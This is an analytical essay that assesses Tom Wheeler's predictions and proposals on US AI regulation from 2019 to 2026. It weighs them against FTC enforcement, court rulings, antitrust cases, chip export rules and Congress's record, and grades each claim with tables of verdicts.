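# Tom Wheeler's predictions on US AI regulation and his proposal for a digital agency

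## What Tom Wheeler said about regulating AI, 2019 to 2026

Tom Wheeler is an American businessman, author and former regulator who argues that the United States needs a new federal agency to oversee digital platforms and artificial intelligence. From 2013 to 2017 he chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the country's telephone, broadcast and cable networks. He later became a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington that has published much of his work on AI.

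Before joining the FCC, Wheeler worked for the industries he later regulated. According to Brookings' profile, *Tom Wheeler*, he ran the trade associations for cable companies (NCTA) and wireless companies (CTIA), and started or helped start several cable, wireless and video firms. At the FCC he led the adoption of net neutrality rules, which required broadband network owners to carry internet traffic without discriminating by source. His writing on AI draws heavily on that episode and on the older history of railroads, telegraphs and telephones.

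### How a US agency gets its powers

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The statute sets out which businesses or conduct the agency covers and whether it may license firms, inspect them, sue them, or write rules that bind a whole industry, a power called rulemaking authority. To make a rule, an agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final version with the force of law. A court can strike down the rule if the agency has gone beyond its statute. A president can appoint an agency's leaders and set its priorities, but cannot give it authority over companies if Congress has not.

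Wheeler's favorite example is his former agency, the FCC. In *Governing the AI transition* (2026), for Brookings, he looked back at the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which updated the Communications Act of 1934 as phone calls, video and data were all turning into the same digital bits. Congress told the FCC to find and open the chokepoints that established companies could use to shut out rivals, and did not try to predict the technology. The FCC followed with more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. Wheeler concedes that "scale won." Broadcasting grew more concentrated, local cable operators merged into a couple of national companies, and much of the old AT&T, which an antitrust suit had broken up, came back together. This precedent is awkward for his proposal to create a similar agency. He takes it as proof that competition policy needs constant vigilance, but a skeptic could just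 as well conclude that an expert agency with a clear mandate may still fail to deliver competition.

### The writings in order

Wheeler's first substantial statement on AI was *History's message about regulating AI*, published by Brookings in 2019. He argued that governments should regulate a technology's effects on people rather than the technology itself. Nineteenth-century regulators, he wrote, dealt with railroad rates and worker safety, not tracks and switches. He thought AI's breadth and speed made it especially difficult to regulate. Earlier rules of this kind "could be centralized in a purpose-built agency or department," but AI would affect so many activities that its oversight had to be "equally pervasive throughout all the activities of government at all levels."

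Wheeler published *Placing a visible hand on the digital revolution* in January 2020. He now argued that agencies designed for coal, oil and steel were a poor fit for an economy built on data. He rejected the companies' offer to police themselves through ethical principles and called for legally enforceable standards for AI. He also wanted regulators to revise as they go, the way software firms do. He did not propose a new body until later that year, when he set out the plan for a Digital Platform Agency. He took up the plan again in a 2021 paper.

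In his commentaries of 2022 and 2023, Wheeler repeatedly complained that Congress had left technology companies to make their own rules, and by April 2023 he was presenting AI as a further reason for a single specialized agency. He raised the same complaint in the subtitle of his book *Techlash: Who Makes the Rules in the Digital Gilded Age?*, published that October. In 2024 he turned to how oversight might work, first in "Licensing AI is not the answer" and then in "With AI, we need both competition and safety," a July article written with Blair Levin, a former FCC official. Wheeler and Levin (2024) proposed a supervised process for writing safety standards, a market that rewards firms for exceeding them, and continuing checks on compliance.

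From 2025, Wheeler shifted his emphasis toward market power, often working with Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department. Wheeler and Baer (2025) used the court ruling in the government's case against Google to call for a forward-looking competition policy in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*. In slides prepared that December, Wheeler (2025) treated AI models as the primary technology and applications as what determines its effects, an idea almost unchanged from 2019.

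Wheeler made the competition argument most fully in a January 2026 speech in Brussels, *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation* (2026). He named data, computing power and the models themselves as three chokepoints. Three companies, he said, control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. Closed models, whose owners keep the inner workings private, account for roughly 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, although open ones are cheaper and often perform comparably. He blamed lock-in, because developers build their applications around one company's interface and then find it costly and risky to switch. A month later, in the Brookings piece on the 1996 Act, he proposed that an "independent expert agency" first guarantee fair access to computing power, models and distribution, subject to national security and safety. The agency would turn to audits, civil rights and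 consumer protection only after that because, in his view, nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test.

In March 2026 he and Baer attacked the Trump administration's new policy framework in *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), for Brookings, writing that the White House had listed AI's harms without asking who held the power to cause them. (They also criticize Google, Amazon and Meta by name, and a note beneath the article discloses that all three are Brookings donors.) In July, after the heads of the leading AI companies had met with the G7 governments in France and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for a US-led standards body, Wheeler responded with *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), also for Brookings. He proposed adding government and civil society to the standards process and making the resulting standards legally enforceable,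 as happened with international rules on money laundering and bank capital. He mistakenly says the Basel Committee, which writes the banking standards, was created after the 2008 crisis, when it actually dates from 1974.

That autumn, Baer and Wheeler argued in *Too little, too late* that antitrust suits brought after the fact cannot keep up with fast-moving technology markets. In October, Wheeler criticized the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments six companies had signed with President Trump, for letting those companies define their own oversight. In November, Wheeler (2026) warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railroad era could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Brookings lists another item by him under December 3, 2026.

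### From pervasive oversight to a single agency

In 2019, Wheeler thought AI was too widespread for one agency to regulate, but by April 2023 he wanted a single agency for it. He does not mention his 2019 position in the January 2020 paper, the Brussels speech, or his 2026 articles on the 1996 Act, the White House framework and the G7, so readers have to infer his reasons for the change from the arguments he makes there.

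The January 2020 paper gives part of the answer. Oversight spread across the whole government is only as good as the agencies that carry it out, and Wheeler had come to think that their statutes, case law and staff habits all belonged to an earlier economy. On that view, "equally pervasive" oversight would have been weak throughout the government.

The other part, probably the larger one, is that what he wanted to regulate had changed. In 2019 he was thinking about uses of AI, in cars, planes, kitchens and wars, and these uses have no natural limit. By 2026 he was thinking about the conduct of the handful of firms that control chips, cloud services and models. One agency can plausibly watch a few companies even if it could never watch every product that runs on their software.

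On this reading, the two positions are compatible. Existing regulators would keep handling AI's effects within their own fields, while the new body would set overall policy and deal directly with the companies that produce AI. Some of his later writing supports this reading. He quotes Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that there is no AI exception to existing laws, so fraud committed with AI is still fraud. In the March 2026 Brookings article, he and Baer say AI is too vast and too diverse to be "a single unified subject," much as he had said in 2019, and a few paragraphs later they ask for an expert federal agency.

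This division of labor is a reasonable reconstruction of what Wheeler means, but it fits his articles only loosely, and he never quite states it in them. In the Brookings piece on the 1996 Act, the new agency oversees both steps of the scheme, and the second step includes civil rights, consumer protection and safety audits, the same effects he had once wanted to spread across government agencies. He does not say there whether the new agency or the FTC would prevail if they disagreed about, say, a deceptive chatbot.

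### How dangerous he thought AI was

Wheeler opened the 2019 Brookings essay with Elon Musk's remark that AI was "summoning the demon." He compared it with a sixteenth-century vicar's warning against printing and an Ohio school board's view that the steam railroad was a device of Satan. He wrote that research toward human-like AI was not moving at the "feared apocalyptic pace," and quoted as evidence Andrew Moore, a former dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, who said that researchers had "pretty much stopped trying to mirror human thinking." Because Wheeler did not see thinking machines as imminent, he argued that policy could concentrate on practical matters such as monopoly and jobs.

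This judgment has held up poorly. By 2026 general-purpose models were doing skilled work in programming, mathematics and many other fields. Moore may well have been right that engineers were not copying the human mind, but training ever larger models on ever more data brought machines close to human abilities anyway. In the same essay, Wheeler described AI's expansion as exponential and named its speed as one of the two main obstacles to regulating it. He might have made a better forecast if he had applied that idea to what the machines would be able to do, as well as to government's ability to keep up.

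His later statements are more careful because they concern priorities rather than timing. In June 2023, when public alarm about AI was high, he said that dystopian fears should not distract from harms already happening. In his Brussels speech in January 2026, he came closer to the language he had once mocked, saying that a handful of people were making decisions with "potentially existential consequences" without meaningful public oversight. He also noted that companies were racing toward artificial general intelligence, equivalent to human intelligence, and cited a McKinsey estimate that worldwide spending on AI data centers would reach $5.2 trillion by 2030. He suspected that the money might be buying control of a bottleneck as much as an invention. Two months later, he and Baer described the concentration of decisions in a few executives as "more immediate and tangible" than "doomsday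 scenarios" of machines escaping human control.

The ranking is open to challenge, because a less immediate danger can still deserve attention first if it is much larger or takes years to prepare for. The two worries are also connected, since a company that answers to nobody is the most free to release an unsafe system. Wheeler seems to have moved some way toward this view since 2019, when he dismissed the subject. In September 2026 he wrote directly about the most advanced models in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which Brookings describes as an evaluation of efforts to regulate frontier AI and of the need for labs to decide with the public interest in mind. That month he also joined his Brookings colleagues Darrell West and Bill Galston for a podcast episode, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*.

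### How to score the claims

Much of what Wheeler writes is advice, such as "Congress should create an agency." Events cannot prove advice true or false, and Congress ignoring it would not show that it was bad. But advice usually rests on a claim about how the world works or where it is heading, and events can test that claim. These are the main testable claims.

| Date | Claim | What would count against it |
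|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Human-like AI is not advancing at the pace people fear | General systems doing skilled human work across many fields within a few years |
| January 2020 | Computing power will grow far more in the 2020s than in the 2010s | A stall in growth |
| January 2020 | Without rules for AI, the firms that dominate search, social media and e-commerce will dominate AI too, through the personal data they hold | Newcomers taking the lead, or personal data mattering little |
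| 2020 to 2024 | Existing regulators cannot govern AI | Those regulators controlling it effectively under their present statutes |
| 2020 to 2024 | Congress leaves technology companies to make their own rules | A binding general federal law on AI |
| July 2024 | Voluntary commitments leave gaps in AI safety | Companies keeping their pledges, with no serious failure outside them |
| February 2026 | Models are becoming a commodity, and profit will move to applications | Model makers keeping high margins on the models themselves |

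Each claim gets one of four verdicts as of early December 2026. It is *right* if events bore it out in substance, and *partly right* if Wheeler got the direction right but the extent, the cause or the companies involved wrong. It is *wrong* if events went the other way, as they did with the 2019 judgment on human-like AI. *Not a forecast* covers recommendations and statements of value, including the proposal for a digital agency and the call for open access to computing power. If a sentence contains both a recommendation and a prediction, the verdict applies only to the prediction.

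Wheeler's claim about computing power was nearly bound to be right, so its accuracy is little evidence of his foresight. The claim relied on Moore's Law, the observation that the power of a microchip doubles every 18 to 24 months. At the slower rate, computing power multiplies by 32 in ten years, so a chip that starts at 1 unit gains 31 units in the first decade and 992 in the second. Even a single doubling in the second decade would add 32 units, more than the first decade's gain. His claim about who would dominate AI was riskier and deserves more weight. Claims he made years ahead also deserve more weight than those he made in 2026 about trends already under way.

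Wheeler's conditional warnings need a separate rule for judging them. A warning that something will happen unless regulators act is wrong only if they do not act and it still does not happen. His November 2026 warning about a crash therefore remains unjudged until a crash happens.

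## The claim that existing regulators could not govern AI

Wheeler built his case against existing regulators gradually, starting before the AI boom. In April 2022, after Microsoft's president suggested creating a new digital regulator, Wheeler wrote *Time for a new digital regulatory authority* for Brookings. He argued that the FTC's leaders were trying to make old statutes work in a new era without "broad rulemaking authority," and that industry would "undoubtedly" challenge them in court. He supported antitrust suits against the dominant platforms but called them "reliably lengthy" and uncertain, and said they would do little about problems such as privacy and misinformation.

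The following spring he applied the same reasoning to AI in *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* (Brookings, 2023), noting that Congress wrote the FTC's principal statute in 1914. He accepted that the FTC, the FCC and the financial regulators would each handle AI's effects in their own sectors. But he wrote that this piecemeal work "should not be confused with establishing a national policy."

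Wheeler developed the argument about speed in *The three challenges of AI regulation*, published by Brookings in June 2023. He called it the Red Queen problem, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only four months after ChatGPT. Congress had modeled its agencies on the factory management of Frederick W. Taylor, who believed in enforcing standard methods, and Wheeler thought this had worked only because industrial technology changed slowly.

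In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, a May 2024 Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), Wheeler extended his 2020 complaint about staff habits to the committees that oversee an agency and the judges who review it. He said they all keep "analog assumptions." If he was right, even a determined, well-led regulator would fail.

### His exception, and Lina Khan's reply

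Wheeler thought existing regulators could already deal with some abuses of AI. In the June 2023 Brookings paper, he wrote that they could act against AI-assisted fraud and against employers whose hiring software discriminates. For these old abuses, "all that is required is regulatory initiative." On the podcast he added that the federal road safety and drug regulators probably had the powers they needed too. His claim that existing regulators could not govern AI applied to harms that Congress had left alone for decades, such as the loss of privacy, and to whatever new dangers AI might bring.

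Mark MacCarthy, a Brookings colleague of Wheeler's, divided the problem in much the same way, but in *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023) he favored giving existing agencies more power, including access to AI models and their training data, and passing separate laws on privacy and manipulation. He also wanted a regulator for digital platforms such as search and social media, but with authority over AI only where those platforms used it. So even if existing regulators lack power, AI may not need its own agency.

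Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, thinks existing law reaches much further than Wheeler thinks it does. In a September 2026 post, reported by Wright (2026) in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, she wrote that enforcers can already charge AI companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products. She relied on a 1934 case in which the Supreme Court let the FTC stop R. F. Keppel & Bro. from selling penny candy to children as a kind of lottery. The practice was not criminal, but the Court ruled for the FTC partly because honest rivals had to copy it or lose business. Khan would apply this reasoning to AI developers that cut corners on safety knowing that competitors may feel forced to follow.

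This is a good answer to the complaint that the statute dates from 1914. Congress used the broad phrase "unfair methods of competition" because it could not list every future abuse. But a case about candy is very different from one about a frontier AI model, and Khan's argument is still a theory about what a court would accept.

In October 2026 Khan again argued in an op-ed that existing laws already apply to AI, and she discussed the op-ed with Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026) in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*. In an interview that ABC News published as *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026), she listed product liability, consumer protection, tort, cybersecurity and public nuisance laws. Most of these work through lawsuits after somebody has been hurt. Khan does not think they are enough either. "Congress needs to legislate," she said in the same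 interview, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

### How fast an old agency can move

Wheeler's former agency provided an early test. On January 21, 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. On February 8 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need a person's consent before using one. The whole thing took 18 days. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million under a separate law against faking caller ID, and the phone company that carried them paid $1 million. (A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in June 2025.)

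The FCC could act that quickly because it was interpreting an existing law. Writing a new rule takes much longer. The FTC's rule against fake consumer reviews, which covers reviews written by AI, took from the fall of 2022 to August 2024. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o during that time.

One of the podcast's hosts, Alan Rozenshtein, objected that technology had also changed enormously between the late nineteenth century and 1960, under the kind of agency Wheeler was calling too slow. Wheeler replied that the telephone took 125 years to reach a billion people and Android less than six. That comparison measures how fast people adopt a technology, but rulemaking is slow mostly because of the notices, comment periods, economic studies and court challenges that Congress and the courts require. A new agency would face the same delays unless its statute removed them. Wheeler knows this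 and wants a different procedure as well as a different agency. He was partly right about speed, since rulemaking is slow, but old agencies can move fast when an existing law fits.

### The FTC's weak rulemaking power and the courts

Wheeler's point about the FTC's rulemaking was correct when he made it. Most agencies have a simpler procedure, but a 1975 law requires the FTC to show that a deceptive or unfair practice is widespread, publish advance notice and offer hearings before it can ban the practice across an industry.

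His forecast that industry would sue was also correct. In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival, ruling that the agency had no authority to issue the ban. The FTC dropped its appeal a year later. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the FTC's "click to cancel" rule, which would have made subscriptions easier to end. Bode and Masnick, in *regulatory capture*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, blame a court "stocked with Trump appointees," but the court's stated reason was that the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that its statute requires for costly rules. Neither rule was about AI, but a general FTC rule on AI would face the same obstacles.

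The Supreme Court had by then made it harder for every agency to defend its reading of an unclear statute. Since 1984, judges had accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided on June 28, 2024, the Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Congress can still leave a question to an agency's discretion, but it has to do so in the statute.

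In January 2025 a federal appeals court cited *Loper Bright* in striking down the net neutrality rules, Wheeler's best-known achievement, which the FCC had revived the year before. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial judges need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 telephone law. The FCC's ruling on AI voices depends on such an interpretation, so a judge hearing a private lawsuit over an AI robocall can now disagree with it.

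These decisions support Wheeler's view that old statutes are a poor basis for governing AI. But the statutes' age matters less than he implied, because the same judges would be skeptical of a vague law passed in 2027. Wheeler recognized part of the difficulty in February 2026, when he wrote for Brookings that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today." Lawmakers setting up a new agency would have the same tendency. He was partly right about the statutes, and right in his narrower claims about FTC rulemaking and the lawsuits.

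### What the FTC did about AI

The FTC has used its existing powers against AI often enough to show that they work. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after the company's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff observed at the time that three of the five involved familiar schemes promising people easy business income. Another was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer." The FTC completed its settlement with DoNotPay in February 2025, after the change of administration, and the company paid $193,000.

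The fifth case was against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. Customers could use it to write detailed product reviews that were not based on experience, and the FTC's 2024 order banned the company from offering a review-writing service. The FTC canceled the order on December 22, 2025. President Trump had told the agency that July, in his AI Action Plan, to review its past orders and undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation, and the Rytr order was the first it set aside, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The agency also concluded that Rytr had not broken the law. It objected to condemning a tool "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner," as Bloomberg Law reported in *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

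The FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, in a statement quoted by the law firm Wiggin and Dana. It had already brought such cases that year, including one in April 2025 against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when testing put the figure at 53 percent. The agency kept its cases about lies told to customers but dropped its attempt to hold a toolmaker responsible for what its users might do, an approach much closer to regulating AI itself. No court or act of Congress forced the reversal, which came under chairman Andrew Ferguson, one of two Republican commissioners who had opposed the Rytr case from the start.

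More recently the FTC has begun to examine the largest AI developers. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots. (Wright places this inquiry in Khan's tenure, but she had left eight months earlier.) A year later the FTC confirmed a wider investigation, as CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The agency had opened it that summer to see whether the companies had violated the FTC Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

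Khan told ABC News on October 4 that the FTC's chairman had said only the president decides what the agency does, and that the idea of a "credible subpoena" from this administration "strains credulity." By October 15 the agency had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas may come to nothing, but the FTC can use its existing powers to force a frontier lab to hand over records about a safety failure. It has no general power to tell the lab beforehand how to test a model, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first offense unless the company has broken a specific rule. Wheeler was right to make an exception for old abuses, and right about the limits of that exception.

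### The antitrust suits

The two biggest technology cases supported what Wheeler wrote in 2022. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and that by then Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube for the same users. The FTC had allowed both purchases when they happened, and the market changed while it was suing to reverse them. The agency appealed in January 2026.

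The Justice Department did better against Google, which it sued in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. But in September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying companies such as Apple to feature its search engine. He did bar exclusive deals and order Google to share some search data with competitors. AI chatbots had become serious rivals to search since the suit began, and he cited them as a reason for restraint.

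Wheeler was right that these suits are slow and uncertain. But the Google case gives his critics some support, because Mehta used the Sherman Act of 1890 to impose a ban on exclusive deals that extends to Google's AI assistant, Gemini.

### The chip export rules

The Commerce Department's control of AI chips is the most serious counterexample to Wheeler's argument. Since October 2022, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licenses to send advanced chips to China, and it has repeatedly extended the rules. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, shipments to Chinese companies' foreign offices have also needed licenses since November 2023. In January 2026, BIS set conditions for selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). A seller may ship China no more than half the volume it ships to US customers, and the buyer must screen for unauthorized remote users.

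Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centers outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that addresses this, which took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work across linked data centers, and those already above it have 90 days to get a license.

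BIS filed this rule for public inspection on November 16 and put it into force three days later, before taking public comments. It could do this because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual rulemaking procedure and from most court review. Commerce is more than a century old, but Congress gave it a broad and recent statute, and it has kept up with a fast-moving industry. This is hard to reconcile with Wheeler's view that old agencies are too inflexible. However, some of the expertise came from outside the agency, as officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to a BIS press release (2026).

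Export controls also serve a different purpose from the one Wheeler had in mind, since they determine who gets the chips. An American company can comply with all of them and still sell an unsafe model to Americans. Under President Biden, BIS did try to control AI models directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered exports of some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including the control on model weights.

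### The missing national policy

Wheeler's remaining point, that action by separate agencies does not produce a national policy, has held up well. *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, a March 2026 Technology Policy Institute paper by the economist Scott Wallsten, lists ways the federal government already directs AI, from chip exports to data center permits and military contracts. The Pentagon, for example, labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Wallsten thinks some of these decisions may be correct, but he finds no strategy connecting them. A 2026 commentary from AEI, a conservative policy institute, warns that the result is a patchwork of state laws. However, the agency Wheeler described in 2023 was for consumer-facing digital services and would not obviously have taken over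 chip exports or military contracts.

The federal government most clearly lacks power over safety testing. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models that September, so Wallsten goes too far in treating the change as the end of government safety testing. But the center can test only models that anyone can download or that companies agree to share. It has no legal power to demand a model, set a binding standard, delay a release or punish a company that ignores its findings.

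### Lack of power, court rulings or political choice

Wheeler attributed weak oversight mainly to what agencies were unable to do. Courts also reduced some agency powers, and a new administration declined to use others.

| Case | Main explanation | Would a new agency have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No mandatory safety tests before release | Lack of power | Yes, if Congress let it require them |
| No general FTC rules on AI | Lack of power, then court rulings | Yes, with a clear statute |
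| Less weight for the FCC's ruling on AI voices | Court rulings | Only if Congress also clarified the law |
| FTC's loss to Meta | Lack of power, since antitrust law required a current monopoly | Perhaps, if it could have acted earlier |
| Limited remedies against Google | A court ruling | Perhaps, with its own competition rules |
| Cancellation of the Rytr order | Political choice | No |
| End of the export control on model weights | Political choice | No |

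The requirement for AI companies to report their safety tests ended because of a political choice. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order developers of the most powerful models to share their test results with the government. President Trump canceled the order in January 2025 in favor of what the Hoover Institution (2026) calls a "light touch" approach. Some Republicans had doubted that the Act authorized the requirement, but no court decided the question.

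A new agency could fix a lack of legal power, but Congress could also fix it by giving the same power to the FTC or Commerce. A new agency would fare better in court only to the extent that its statute was clearer than the old ones. It would not solve the problem of political choice, because a president who can remove its commissioners could leave its powers unused too. Wheeler's overall claim is therefore *partly right*. Existing regulators had no general authority over how companies build and release AI models, but they had more power than he suggested, and some of the most important gaps opened after January 2025 because the government stopped using that power.

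## The expectation that Congress would not act

In his commentaries, talks and interviews from 2022 to 2024, Wheeler never predicted that Congress would keep failing to regulate AI, although his complaints about Congress are easy to read that way. The one time he looked ahead, he predicted that Congress would regulate it.

### What Wheeler said about Congress

In March 2022, European negotiators agreed on the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can treat their competitors. In response, Wheeler wrote for Brookings, in *U.S. regulatory inaction opened the doors for the EU to step up*, that Congress had held "innumerable hearings" on the platforms and produced little. A year later, in *The UK and EU establish positions as regulatory first movers*, also for Brookings, he called the United States "AWOL." He still assumed that Congress would eventually act, writing of when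 it "finally does get around to" online oversight. That June, he wrote for Brookings that whether the country would quickly follow Europe on AI "very much remains to be seen."

Wheeler had two good chances to be more definite about whether Congress would act. At the first, the launch of his book *Techlash* on October 31, 2023, he gave no odds. He appeared with two Democratic senators, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Techlash* (2023), the moderator, Cecilia Kang of the New York Times, said she had watched more than a dozen privacy bills fail to pass and asked about the real chances of legislation. Welch thought Congress would eventually create an agency, but said "Who knows" about the timing. Bennet was "absolutely sure" it would happen before he died. Michael Nelson of the Carnegie Endowment, who had worked on telecommunications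 law in the Clinton White House, put the chance of a comprehensive digital agency at one in a thousand.

Wheeler had a second chance to predict whether Congress would act when he appeared on the Lawfare podcast in May 2024. Rozenshtein suggested that gridlock might make it much harder to create a new agency than to strengthen existing ones. As Frazier and colleagues recorded, Wheeler defended the need for the agency without estimating its prospects. He praised a group of senators for producing a bipartisan plan that included $32 billion for AI research. In a television interview the same year, Radio Ink reported, he judged policymakers' past record, saying that they had "failed" on AI in the US.

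Wheeler made his one forecast in *Rebalancing the public and private interest, a regulatory opportunity*, an undated guest article about the book for the Danish consultancy Strand Consult. He was "optimistic" that Congress would respond if Americans kept demanding oversight. Farmers had founded the Grange movement in 1867, partly to resist the railroads, and Congress took 20 years to create a railroad regulator and almost 20 more to give it real enforcement power. Wheeler concluded that reform "always takes a long period of time," though he thought it needed to go faster now.

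Wheeler set no date for this forecast, so events up to December 2026 cannot prove it wrong. On the railroad timetable, a public that turned against the technology companies around 2018 would not get a regulator until the late 2030s. Events can test the claim in all these writings that Congress was letting the companies make their own rules, and the implication that this would not change soon.

### What Congress did

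| Measure | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act, 2021 | Stop dominant platforms from favoring their own products | Cleared a Senate committee 16–6, but got no floor vote |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Set national privacy rules | Cleared a House committee 53–2, but got no floor vote |
| Digital Platform Commission Act (Bennet and Welch), 2022 and 2023 | Create an agency for digital platforms | No committee vote |
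| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (Graham and Warren), 2023 | Create an agency that could license dominant platforms | No committee vote |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Ban publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes | Became law |
| Ten-year bar on state AI laws, 2025 | Stop states from regulating AI | Passed the House, but the Senate removed it 99–1 |

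The Bennet and Welch bill was the closest Congress came to Wheeler's plan, and Bennet called him the idea's "progenitor." Bennet introduced the bill in May 2022, and Welch, then a congressman, sponsored the House version. After Welch moved to the Senate, the two reintroduced it on May 18, 2023, with new text that covered AI. Two days earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate committee that he favored a new agency to license powerful AI systems. But when Kang asked Bennet and Welch whether any Republicans supported their bill, neither named one. A Republican, Lindsey Graham, did sponsor the rival bill with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, but it advanced no further than theirs.

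A tracker kept by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, lists more than 150 AI bills from 2023 and 2024. None became law, although Congress did put some AI provisions into its annual defense acts. In his February 2026 Brookings piece on the 1996 Act, Wheeler counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress.

The Take It Down Act is the clearest exception. The House passed it 409–2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The FTC enforces the removal rule.

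Welch, an ally of Wheeler's, had argued at the book launch that the "one-off approach is never going to make it" and that Congress would give up and accept an agency. Instead, Congress passed a one-off bill and gave the work to an existing regulator. In Brookings' *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023), MacCarthy had warned that Congress might "shrink from the arduous and expensive task of institution building" and hand new duties to the FTC. A separate agency might then take "years or even decades." He pointed out that the Commerce Department had overseen interstate communications for more than 20 years before the FCC took over in 1934.

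Wheeler's description was still right, because the law about intimate images is narrow and Congress had passed no general law on AI by early December 2026.

### Whether company power explains the stall

In the March 2022 article, Wheeler noted that four of the world's five most valuable companies were American digital firms and said their political power had made lawmakers "fear to tread." Europe had no digital firms of that size to protect. A year later, he wrote that the platforms had used that power to keep Congress from acting.

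Lobbying surely mattered, but the 2022 privacy bill, the best-supported bill in the table, failed largely because two Democrats who wanted privacy legislation objected to its terms. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws. California's was stronger in some respects, and Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, declined to bring the bill to a vote in that form. Maria Cantwell, the chair of the Senate's commerce committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

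The 2025 vote on state AI laws fits his explanation even less well. Large technology companies and their investors wanted the ten-year bar, and the president's party controlled both chambers, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. If the companies had simply controlled Congress, they would have won. Like most organized interests in Washington, they seem to be much better at stopping a bill than at passing one.

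Nelson illustrated the general problem with a telecommunications bill from his own experience. The Clinton White House wrote what he called a slim bill in 1994, but existing agencies did not want to lose power, and each part of the industry inserted language to hold back the others. Two years later it had become a "monster bill," and seven years of lawsuits followed. A bill to create an AI agency would upset at least as many people.

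### How hard this was to predict

Congress passed 274 of more than 16,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, or about 1.7 percent. At that rate, any particular AI bill would have had about a 98 percent chance of failing.

Predicting that all 150 or so AI bills would fail was safer than the average passage rate suggests. At that rate, about 1.7 percent, two or three of them should have passed, and if the bills' fates had been independent, the chance of every one failing would have been 0.983 to the 150th power, or about 8 percent. But many of the bills covered the same ground and stalled over the same disputes, so they tended to fail together. The average also overstates the chances of a substantive bill, because many of the laws Congress passes only name a post office or extend a program.

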